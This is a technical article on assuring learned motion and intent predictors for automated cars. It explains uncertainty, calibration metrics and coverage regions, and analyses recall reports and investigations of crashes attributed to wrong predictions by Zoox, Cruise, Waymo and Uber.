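# Safety assurance of learned intent predictors in automated driving: calibration, uncertainty and rare manoeuvres

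## What an intent predictor does and what it means to assure one

An intent predictor is the component of an automated driving system that forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Engineers also call it a behaviour, motion or trajectory predictor. Today it is usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic. For each nearby driver, cyclist or pedestrian, it outputs a short list of possible futures with a weight on each, and a separate planner uses the list to choose the automated car's path and speed. Assuring the predictor means giving good reasons to believe, before the car drives on public roads, that wrong forecasts will not lead to harm more often than a stated limit allows.

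Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, about 45 mph) along a suburban road. Ahead of it, another car is creeping out of a driveway, and its driver may pull into the lane or stop at the kerb. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, the automated car needs 67 m to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and 25 m if it brakes about as hard as dry tarmac permits, at 8 m/s². If it is more than 67 m away, it can wait to see what the other driver does. If it is less than 25 m away, it can no longer stop in time. It crosses the 42 m in between in about two seconds, and what it should do there depends on how likely the other car is to pull out.

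### From tracks and a map to a few weighted futures

Since the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, developers have mostly split the driving task into modules (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, 2025). The perception module turns camera, laser and radar data into a list of objects and follows each object over time to produce a track, a history of where it has been. The predictor uses the tracks and a map to produce forecasts. The planner uses the forecasts to pick a path, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some current driving systems have no separate predictor, and a single network maps sensor data straight to a planned path or to the controls. These systems output no explicit forecast to check, and Wang and colleagues list interpretability and verification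 among the systems' open problems.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset illustrates what a predictor receives and what it has to forecast. Waymo, the robotaxi company, published it for research. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities. According to *Motion*, the page that documents the format, Waymo cuts these scenes into windows of 91 samples, a tenth of a second apart: ten past, one present and 80 future. The predictor receives the first eleven, which span one second, and has to forecast the remaining eight seconds. This horizon is longer than the three to six seconds used in the other datasets that Ettinger and colleagues compare.

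For every road user and every sample, the track gives a position, a velocity, a heading, the object's dimensions and a flag for whether the measurement is valid. A label identifies the road user as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The map contains lane centres, lane and road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs, together with the state of each traffic signal and the lanes it controls. Waymo added driveways to the map in March 2023, so a network trained on an earlier release would have had no map entry for the driveway from which the creeping car emerges. Any network given this format would also have very little motion to use, because a car travelling at 1 m/s covers only one metre in one second of history.

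Inside the network the work has three stages. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ModeSeq*, write them as

$$\Psi = \mathrm{Encoder}(S), \qquad \{m_1,\dots,m_K\} = \mathrm{Decoder}(\Psi), \qquad (\hat{y}_k, \hat{\phi}_k) = \mathrm{Head}(m_k),$$

where $S$ is the scene, that is, the tracks and the map. The encoder turns each map element, and each road user at each time step, into a vector of numbers. It then updates these vectors by attention, an operation that mixes into one vector a weighted portion of others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. In their design the mixing runs across time for a single road user, then from the map to the road user, then between road users, and then through the same cycle again. By the end, the vectors for the creeping car carry information about its recent speed, the lane in front of it and the automated car coming down that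 lane. The decoder draws on the encoded scene, $\Psi$, to produce $K$ further vectors, one per candidate future. The head, a pair of small networks, converts each into a trajectory $\hat{y}_k$ and a confidence score $\hat{\phi}_k$.

Each trajectory with its score is called a mode. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules of a public contest on the dataset, requires forecasts for up to eight road users per scene and allows at most six modes for each. The trajectory in each mode has 16 positions, half a second apart. For the car in the driveway, one mode might end at the kerb, another in the automated car's lane, and another on the far side of the road after a turn across both lanes.

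The scores are not yet probabilities. Waymo's contest uses only their ranking and does not require them to sum to 1. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, hold that the ranking is enough for uses such as planning. That is hard to accept in the driveway case. If pulling out ranks second behind stopping, the planner still needs its probability, because a 2% chance and a 40% chance call for different speeds. A developer who wants to reason about risk has to turn the scores into probabilities and reserve some probability for futures that none of the six modes covers.

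How developers train these networks makes that harder. A recording contains only one of the several outcomes that were possible in each scene. The standard method, winner-take-all training, compares every mode with the recorded future and corrects the network only on the mode that came closest. Zhou and colleagues explain in *ModeSeq* that this tends to produce near-duplicate trajectories with scores that hardly distinguish them. In the driveway scene, all six modes might be slightly different ways of stopping. Zhou and colleagues instead decode the modes one after another, so that each new mode depends on those already produced, which encourages it to differ from them.

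Learned predictors can still be much more accurate than a simple rule. Ettinger and colleagues measured the average distance between the path a vehicle took and the nearest predicted path over eight seconds. Assuming that every vehicle keeps its present velocity gave an error of 11.0 m. A basic network that received only the vehicle's own history had an error of 2.63 m, which fell to 1.34 m when they added the map, the traffic signals and the other road users. Adding only the map reduced it to 1.54 m, so most of the improvement over the basic network came from knowing where the lanes run. The comparison with the rule somewhat favours the networks, because they made six guesses and the rule made one.

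These results come from cleaner inputs than a moving car has. Ettinger and colleagues generated the tracks after the drives, with software that did not have to run in real time and could use frames from before and after each moment. They did this so that researchers could study behaviour without sensor noise. But a predictor on the road has to use the perception output available at that moment, and Wang and colleagues criticise the field's benchmarks in general for assuming noise-free input.

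### Intent, manoeuvre and trajectory

Intent is what a person means to do. A manoeuvre is a named action, such as pulling out, cutting in, yielding or stopping. A trajectory is a series of positions over time, and is the only one of the three that the recordings contain.

Researchers have to use rules to infer manoeuvres from the trajectories. Waymo's contest sorts recorded paths into eight shapes, including straight, left, right U-turn and stationary. A car yielding at the end of a driveway and a car parked there both count as stationary. To find interesting encounters for the dataset, Ettinger and colleagues wrote database queries for events such as a lane change at a given time, or two paths that cross within a given interval.

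Intent cannot be computed in this way. If the driver in the driveway means to pull out but notices the automated car and waits, the track shows a stationary car, just as it would if the driver were waiting for a passenger. One of the dataset's own illustrations shows a vehicle accelerating onto a street after an oncoming vehicle has turned off. Ettinger and colleagues explain that it moved only after making sure of the other's intention, which is a sensible interpretation, but the data contain only the two vehicles' positions. Some datasets do include intentions. In PIE, a collection of pedestrian videos from Toronto listed by Wang and colleagues, people added them to the footage as annotations. The field also sometimes uses "intent" to refer to manoeuvres. IntentNet, an early network that combined perception with prediction, has an "intent" output that consists of manoeuvres such as turning,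 going straight and yielding.

The gap between what a driver intends and what the car does matters little for most safety purposes, since a collision depends on where the car goes. It matters more when the automated car's own behaviour changes the outcome. A driver waiting for traffic to pass before pulling out may go as soon as the automated car slows down, taking this for an invitation. A thousand recordings in which the approaching car held its speed and the other driver waited are weak evidence about what happens when the approaching car brakes. Forecasting road users together partly addresses this problem. In a companion contest, Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, entrants submit up to six joint futures for a pair of road users, so "one turns off and the other pulls out" can be a single forecast with a single score.

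### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a perfect predictor could not predict with certainty what the car in the driveway will do, because some drivers in exactly that position pull out and others wait. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it remains however much data the developer collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, and more data would reduce it. It would dominate if a tractor towing a boat on a trailer were creeping out of the driveway and the training set contained nothing like it. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2024) applies this distinction to trajectory prediction. Its example of aleatoric uncertainty is a T-junction where a vehicle may be equally likely to turn left or right.

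They also show how to measure the two separately. The method needs several networks in place of one, for instance copies that the developer has trained from different random starting points. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x, D)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{W}\,[\,H(y \mid x, W)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; W \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

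Here $y$ is the future, $x$ the observed scene, $D$ the training data and $W$ the weights of one particular network. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged forecast. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, and it measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose ten networks each forecast whether a vehicle will pull out or stop. If all ten put 50% on pulling out, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If five put 95% on pulling out and the other five put 5%, the average and the total are the same, but each network's own forecast has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic. A planner should distinguish these two cases, but it can't if it receives only the averaged 50%. When the networks agree, the planner can use the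 50% and slow the car accordingly. When they split, the 50% is only a result of averaging and the true frequency could be nearly anything, so it is sensible to drive more cautiously and record more such scenes later. Distelzweig and colleagues note that most current trajectory predictors model only the aleatoric part. A single network of that type can output a confident forecast for the tractor and the boat.

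Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defines it as the inherent randomness of vehicle behaviour. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) links it mainly to sensor noise, limited range and low resolution. These definitions can be reconciled because which uncertainty is irreducible depends on the predictor's inputs. For example, the Waymo tracks don't include indicator lights or where a driver is looking. A predictor that receives only these tracks can't distinguish two drivers who differ only in those respects, however many tracks it is trained on, but adding camera data might make this possible.

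The spread can also be expressed in different ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization* adds up covariances, which describe the spread of positions around one central path. That is reasonable on a highway, where most of the uncertainty is about how far along its lane a vehicle will be. Distelzweig and colleagues prefer entropy because covariance is less suited to forecasts with several distinct modes. In the driveway scene, the car may stop at the kerb or drive off down the road. The central path between these has it halting half in the lane, which may be the least likely outcome.

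Neither these distinctions nor accuracy shows whether the stated probabilities are right. Two predictors might output the same two paths for the driveway scene, one where the car stops and one where it pulls out, but the first predictor gives pulling out a probability of 30% and the second gives it 2%. The common accuracy score measures the distance from the recorded path to the nearest predicted path and ignores the probabilities, so the two predictors tie. If cars in such scenes pull out three times in ten, only the first predictor is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) shows the same problem in three versions of a real pedestrian predictor that differed only in the training objective. On the ZARA recordings, all three missed the true position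 by 0.42 m on average, but their regions meant to contain 39% of true positions contained about 35%, 67% and 90%. On other recordings, the version with the standard objective made the more dangerous error of drawing regions that were too small, so those meant to contain 86% of true positions contained 67%.

### What assurance asks

Assurance begins by identifying hazards, which are situations that can lead to harm. In the driveway scene, the obvious hazard is that the predictor underestimates the chance of the other vehicle pulling out, so the automated car keeps its speed and the two collide. The opposite hazard is that the predictor overestimates this chance at every driveway, so the car brakes hard for vehicles that were never going to move and is eventually hit from behind. A developer cannot address one hazard simply by making the other worse.

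The next step is to state a claim specific enough to be false. "The predictor is accurate" is too vague. A claim that might be specific enough is that, within the operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which the developer has approved the system), when a car creeps out of a driveway and the predictor gives it less than a 5% chance of pulling out, it pulls out in fewer than 5% of cases. Whether 5% is good enough depends on the planner. One pull-out in twenty is far too many if the planner holds 20 m/s because of the forecast, but a poor forecast does little harm if the planner slows for every creeping car anyway.

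The evidence for such a claim would be a count of outcomes in recordings not used in training, with tracks from the car's own perception rather than a cleaned-up dataset. The selection of scenes also matters. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately searched for interactions and favoured road users that did not simply drive straight on. This is good for training, but the share of cars pulling out in their data may not match the share on the road. Developers assemble hazards, claims and evidence into a structured argument called a safety case, and published standards set expectations for it.

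Ordinary verification, the mature way to check safety-critical software, compares a program with a specification. For example, an engineer specifies that the brake controller must respond within 50 milliseconds, reviews the code, runs tests that exercise every branch, and in strict cases proves mathematically that the requirement holds. These methods are not enough to assure an intent predictor, but they can establish that it delivers a forecast on time in every cycle, that its outputs are finite numbers, and that no predicted car corners faster than tyres allow.

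Conventional software assurance methods do not settle whether 5% is the right probability that a car waiting in a driveway will pull out. The correct output is the frequency with which drivers pull out in such a scene, and engineers who could specify that in advance would hardly need to train a network. No single test can show that the forecast is wrong, because a car that pulls out after a 5% forecast may be one of the five in a hundred that were expected to. Testing every branch of the code also achieves little, because much the same arithmetic runs for every scene. The differences between scenes lie in a very large number of learned weights, and a reviewer cannot tell from these what the network will output for a driveway behind a hedge. Retraining the network to fix one kind of scene may also shift its forecasts for all the others, so earlier test results do not automatically carry over.

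Some tools can prove properties of neural networks, for example that small changes in a track never change a forecast by more than a given amount. But a forecast can be stable in that sense and still be wrong, so the claim about the driveway has to rest on a statistical comparison of many forecasts with their outcomes, and on an argument that the scenes used in that comparison resemble the ones the car will meet.

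## Crashes and recalls blamed on wrong predictions

A crash resembling the driveway scene happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car. Zoox traced the crash to a wrong prediction about a vehicle creeping out of a driveway. US rules require companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, in a Part 573 report. Robotaxi recalls seldom require a garage visit, because the operator usually owns the whole fleet and has already installed new software by the time it files the report.

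Zoox, Cruise and Waymo have filed reports that attribute collisions at least partly to wrong predictions, and longer investigations cover crashes in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. In some cases the software relied too heavily on one possible future, and in others it applied a motion model that did not fit an unusual object. In Tempe it repeatedly discarded its record of a pedestrian's past movement.

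### Too much confidence in one future

According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault could occur when the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, then stopped. The software might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane. The planner could then choose a path that left the robotaxi unable to respond in time when the vehicle stopped. Nobody was injured in the Las Vegas crash, and the filing does not give the impact speed.

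Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. It resumed service on slower roads two days later, after concluding from simulation and analysis that the fault arose only above 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated all 270 affected vehicles. Zoox does not explain the speed threshold, but stopping distance may be the reason. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 8 m to stop from 25 mph and 20 m from 40 mph, so it has much less room to recover from a wrong forecast at the higher speed.

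The software predicted that the other driver would pull out, but the driver stopped. Having a predictor assume the more dangerous behaviour does not make it safe if the planner's response works only when that behaviour happens. Zoox does not describe the path its car took, but suppose a vehicle emerges from a driveway on the right and the software predicts that it will cross the road. The planner might steer right, into the space that would open behind the vehicle. If the vehicle stops with its bonnet in the lane, it blocks that space. With a forecast split between stopping and pulling out, the planner could choose a response that works in both cases, such as slowing early, though how much to slow depends on how harmful each error would be.

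Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, had a similar crash on 3 June 2022. One of its driverless cars was making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear quarter panel.

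The other driver's lane was good evidence of a turn, but their speed was evidence against one. Tyres that can supply 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration limit a car to about 10 m/s (22 mph) on a corner with a 12 m radius, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning. The filing does not show whether the other car was slowing, or how far away it was, when the software made its forecast, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the forecast was. Cruise maintains that its car had to take one of two risks and took the one less likely to cause a serious collision. But here too, the car's response to the expected danger put it in the other driver's actual path.

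The police report found the other driver most at fault. Cruise suspended unprotected left turns and reduced its service area, then on 6 July released an update to all 80 vehicles that improved prediction in conditions like these. Cruise determined that the new software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. The filing contains no information on injuries.

A correct forecast can also support a dangerous plan. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise car was accelerating away from a traffic light when a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. In a technical analysis published with Cruise's investigation (Cruise, 2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent describes the predictor as a deep-learning model. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses that analysis to reconstruct the sequence. The pedestrian was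 in the car's lane for 2.6 seconds. In that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived.

She did leave the Cruise car's lane in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran her over and dragged her. The earlier forecast did not cause that collision. But if she had stumbled or turned back while crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car would have been approaching her at more than twice its original speed. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever they expect the pedestrian to do next.

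### A wrong motion model for an unusual object

Most road users move in ways that a predictor can learn from many examples. Cars travel roughly where their wheels point, and the back of a vehicle follows the front. Cruise and Waymo each had a crash with a vehicle that did not fit one of these patterns.

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software at first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it, so the car began braking too late.

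The rear of a bus does follow the front, but the software wrongly gave more weight to an assumption about the front, which the sensors could no longer detect, than to the slowing of the rear directly ahead. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, so its cars had driven with it for ten weeks. Cruise updated all 300 vehicles two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause. The filing does not mention the impact speed or whether anyone was hurt.

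On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out into the lane to its right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's future motion. Relative speeds were low and nobody was injured. Waymo updated all 444 vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

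Waymo does not disclose what its software predicted, but the pickup's orientation and position made it difficult. It faced the cars behind it, as an oncoming vehicle would, while moving away from them. It was also beside the tow truck, whereas a towed vehicle usually follows in line. A simple forecast that the pickup would keep its present velocity would probably have been close, because the tow truck was travelling straight. Such constant-velocity forecasts are far less accurate than a trained network on Waymo's research dataset, but they may still do better on rare objects that the network has not learned.

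The second collision also illustrates that every car in a fleet running the same software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas if one human driver misjudges a strange load, the next may well judge it correctly. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which is a reason to expect few crashes. But rarity doesn't make any single encounter safer, and both of the encounters that Waymo describes ended in contact.

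### Discarded history

The most detailed account of a prediction failure concerns a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A car that Uber was testing with an operator at the wheel hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, obtained the car's recorded data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

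Uber's software predicted paths from two inputs. One was the object's tracking history, meaning its previously detected positions. The other was a goal that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually received the goal of travelling along that lane. Objects classed as "other" received no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The NTSB's timeline shows the effect:

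| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
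| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her classification, it lost the record of her sideways movement across the road, the one fact that would have revealed the danger. Even when the classification briefly stayed the same, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and the software had a little history to use, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have used her observed velocity to predict that she would cross. But the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

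At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner set a path around an object classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds the car could no longer steer clear, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², reached gradually, and the car would not brake that hard if the crash was unavoidable. Under these limits a car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed. A correct forecast at any point in the first three seconds of tracking would therefore have left enough room to stop. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed slightly for a planned turn.

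The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a television show streaming on a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The prediction failure became fatal because other protections were also missing, including the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving.

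Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her crossing and braked in time. The simulation does not show how much the retained history contributed, because the new version also recognised her as a pedestrian. Retaining history can also cause errors. Cruise's software relied on outdated information about the front of the bus in the bus crash, so a predictor also needs to discard earlier observations when newer ones contradict them.

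### Gaps in the evidence

The companies seldom explain why a predictor erred. Waymo (2025) gave slightly more detail in a recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses. It linked the behaviour to a release of 20 August 2025 that included changes to "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". After the release, the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding a priority vehicle, and the car moved off. The existing features for making way had not caused this before, so a change to the predictor had disrupted a part of the system that relied on it. Waymo reported no collisions, but according to The Machine Record, a site that tracks such cases, NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked.

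None of these filings includes the probabilities the predictor output. Zoox called its forecast inaccurately confident but did not say whether the software had assigned a probability of 70% or 99.9% to the other driver pulling out. Even with that number, one crash could not show that the predictor was badly calibrated. That would also require data on similar forecasts that caused no problems, which the filings leave out.

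The companies also write the filings themselves, so they decide what to call the cause, and their assurances that a crash would not recur rest mostly on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Cruise wrote that it filed its 2022 report partly in deference to NHTSA, and described the crash as a single exceptional event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. A crash rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, and the standard 95% interval here runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in five million. The total also includes turns with no oncoming traffic, so it does not show how often the software would fail when a speeding car approached in the turn lane.

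Crash and recall records leave out near misses, and there may be a great many of them. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records that, when the agency investigated whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians, the company identified 1,113 reports involving a pedestrian conflict, five of which were collisions. Not all of these conflicts involved wrong forecasts, and the summary does not break them down by cause. The investigation ended after Cruise recalled its software for its behaviour after a collision and then went out of business, so it never established whether the cars were cautious enough. The acceleration towards the woman in the crosswalk would probably have stayed unknown too if another driver had not hit her seconds later.

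Wrong predictions that make a car brake unnecessarily are even harder to find in these records, because if another vehicle then hits the car from behind, the report is likely to describe a rear-end crash caused by the driver behind. Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in roughly the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

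## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

A developer can check whether a predictor is well calibrated from recordings of ordinary driving, before any crash happens, but not from crash reports. Of all the cars that the predictor gave a 90% chance of pulling out, about 90% should have done so. The same check works for the regions where it predicts a road user will be at a given moment.

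### Checking the probability of a manoeuvre

A calibration check needs an event that clearly happens or does not. A good example, from *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026), is whether a vehicle on a motorway changes to the left lane, changes to the right lane, or does neither within the next $h$ seconds, where $h$ is between one and six. The predictor gives a probability for each outcome, and the recording shows which one occurred.

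Let $f(X)$ be the probability that a predictor gives to an event in scene $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of methods for correcting probabilities after training, writes the condition for calibration as

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

To test calibration, an engineer sorts a large number of forecasts into bins by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). For each bin, the engineer plots the share of cases in which the event happened against the average stated probability. On the resulting reliability diagram, a calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. If cars with a stated 90% chance of pulling out did so only 70% of the time, their point falls below the diagonal. At the low end of the scale, the dangerous error is understating the probability, which puts the point above the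 diagonal, as when cars with a stated 2% chance pulled out 10% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average stated probability and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of events that happened. Because each bin counts in proportion to its size, a bin that holds 1% of the forecasts and is wrong by 30 percentage points adds only 0.003. A predictor can therefore have a very low ECE and still be badly wrong in the few cases where a wrong forecast could cause a crash.

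When there are more than two possible outcomes, it also matters which probabilities the engineer checks. *CalArena* distinguishes top-class calibration, which concerns only the likeliest outcome, from full calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to match what happens. Suppose a predictor gives a car in a driveway an 80% chance of stopping, a 15% chance of turning into the near lane and joining the traffic ahead, and a 5% chance of crossing to the far side and blocking the road. A test of top-class calibration could confirm the 80%, but it would not show whether the 15% and 5% are right.

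The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. Unlike ECE, both scores also improve when a predictor separates risky cases from safe ones.

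### An error that the average hides

Suppose a predictor gives every one of 10,000 cars a 1% chance of cutting in, and 100 of them do. The reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. But 60 of the 100 were among the 500 cars near a merge, so the true rate was 12% there and 0.4% among the other 9,500 cars. A safety claim such as "of the cars given less than a 5% chance, fewer than 5% cut in" is therefore true of the whole set but false near merges, where accurate predictions matter most.

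A better predictor would have given 12% near merges and 0.4% elsewhere. Its ECE would also be zero, so ECE does not distinguish the two predictors. The Brier score falls by only 6%, from 0.0099 to 0.0093, because the difference between 1% and 12% is tiny when squared, although a planner should respond to them differently. The logarithmic score falls by 21%, from 0.056 to 0.044, which makes it a better choice for rare manoeuvres.

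The 1% forecast is right on average only while one car in twenty is near a merge. If the company adds a route where one in five is, cars there will cut in 2.7% of the time, but the forecast will still be 1%.

Cruise's crash of June 2022 may have involved an error of this kind. Most cars in a lane reserved for buses and right turns presumably do turn right. A high predicted probability of turning could have been well calibrated across all these cars but badly wrong for the few that approach at 40 mph. The filing contains no data to show whether this happened.

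An early reliability diagram for an automated car's predictor has the same weakness. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic et al., 2018) describes a network that Uber's researchers trained on 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. For each vehicle, the network predicted three possible six-second paths and gave each a probability. The researchers grouped the paths by probability and computed how often the paths in each group were the closest of the three to what the vehicle did. These frequencies closely matched the predicted probabilities, so the researchers concluded that the probabilities were well calibrated.

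The plot pools all the test cases, and in 95% of them the vehicle went roughly straight, so the probabilities for turns could have been badly calibrated without moving the points much. The plot also only checks how often each path was the closest of the three, and the closest path may still be a poor forecast. In right turns, even the best of the likelier paths was 5.2 m off after six seconds. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, they leave no probability for a future unlike any of the paths. Uber's training method did suit the purpose, because it applied the logarithmic score to which path would be closest, and the network scored best when its probabilities matched how often that happened.

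Later methods often drop this property. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou and colleagues describe their confidence scores as calibrated, but they mainly train the network to rank the modes correctly. One loss term penalises the network unless the mode that matched the recording scores at least 0.1 higher than the modes that did not. Another, the focal loss, gives less weight to cases the network already gets right. In general, neither term is smallest when the scores equal the true frequencies.

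A developer can look for hidden errors by drawing a separate diagram for each kind of scene, such as merges, driveways and turn lanes, but this requires more data. If 60 of 500 cars cut in, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 9% to 15%, which is narrow enough to reject a forecast of 1%. Manoeuvres that happen once in many thousands of encounters require far larger recordings. A later section covers how accurate such small probabilities are in practice.

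### Checking the region around a predicted position

Many predictors describe a road user's position at each future moment by a two-dimensional Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that gives the spread in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance expresses an error in units of that spread:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the true position. If the predicted standard deviation is 2 m along the lane and 0.5 m across it, being 2 m too far forward and being 0.5 m too far to the side both give $d^2 = 1$.

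If the forecast is right, $d^2$ is the sum of the squares of two independent standard normal variables. It then follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a very simple tail:

$$P(d^2 > t) = e^{-t/2}.$$

Setting this equal to a chosen miss probability $\delta$ gives the threshold $t = -2\ln\delta$. The points with $d^2 \le t$ form an ellipse, and the true position should fall outside it with probability $\delta$. For $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is 5.99 and the ellipse reaches 2.45 standard deviations from the mean. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the threshold is 27.6 and the ellipse reaches 5.26 standard deviations.

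Ellipses that reach one, two and three standard deviations should contain 39%, 86% and 99% of true positions. The familiar figures of 68%, 95% and 99.7% apply to one dimension and overstate the coverage of an ellipse. An ellipse of two standard deviations will miss about one position in seven, not one in twenty, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the true errors are 1.5 times as wide as the predictor states. Every $d^2$ is then $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as large as it should be, so the true position misses the region with probability

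$$e^{-t/(2 \times 2.25)} = \delta^{1/2.25}.$$

For $\delta = 5\%$, the actual miss rate is 26%, so the supposed 95% region covers about 74%. For $\delta$ of one in a million, it is 0.2%, or about one miss in 460. The same error in width makes the actual miss rate about five times the stated rate in the first case and more than 2,000 times in the second.

If the errors are only 10% wider than stated, the 95% region still covers 92% of cases, which many engineers would accept. But the region meant to miss once in a million cases misses about once in 91,000. A good result at 95% is therefore very weak evidence for a claim about one in a million. These figures assume that the true errors are Gaussian. If large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, the one-in-a-million region misses even more often.

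The chi-squared law applies to a single Gaussian, not directly to a forecast with several modes. Measuring $d^2$ from the mode that turned out closest understates the uncertainty the planner faced, because the planner had to act before the closest mode could be known. The engineer has to check both the probabilities of the modes and the spread around each, or test the combined coverage of all the regions.

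### What the benchmark scores reward

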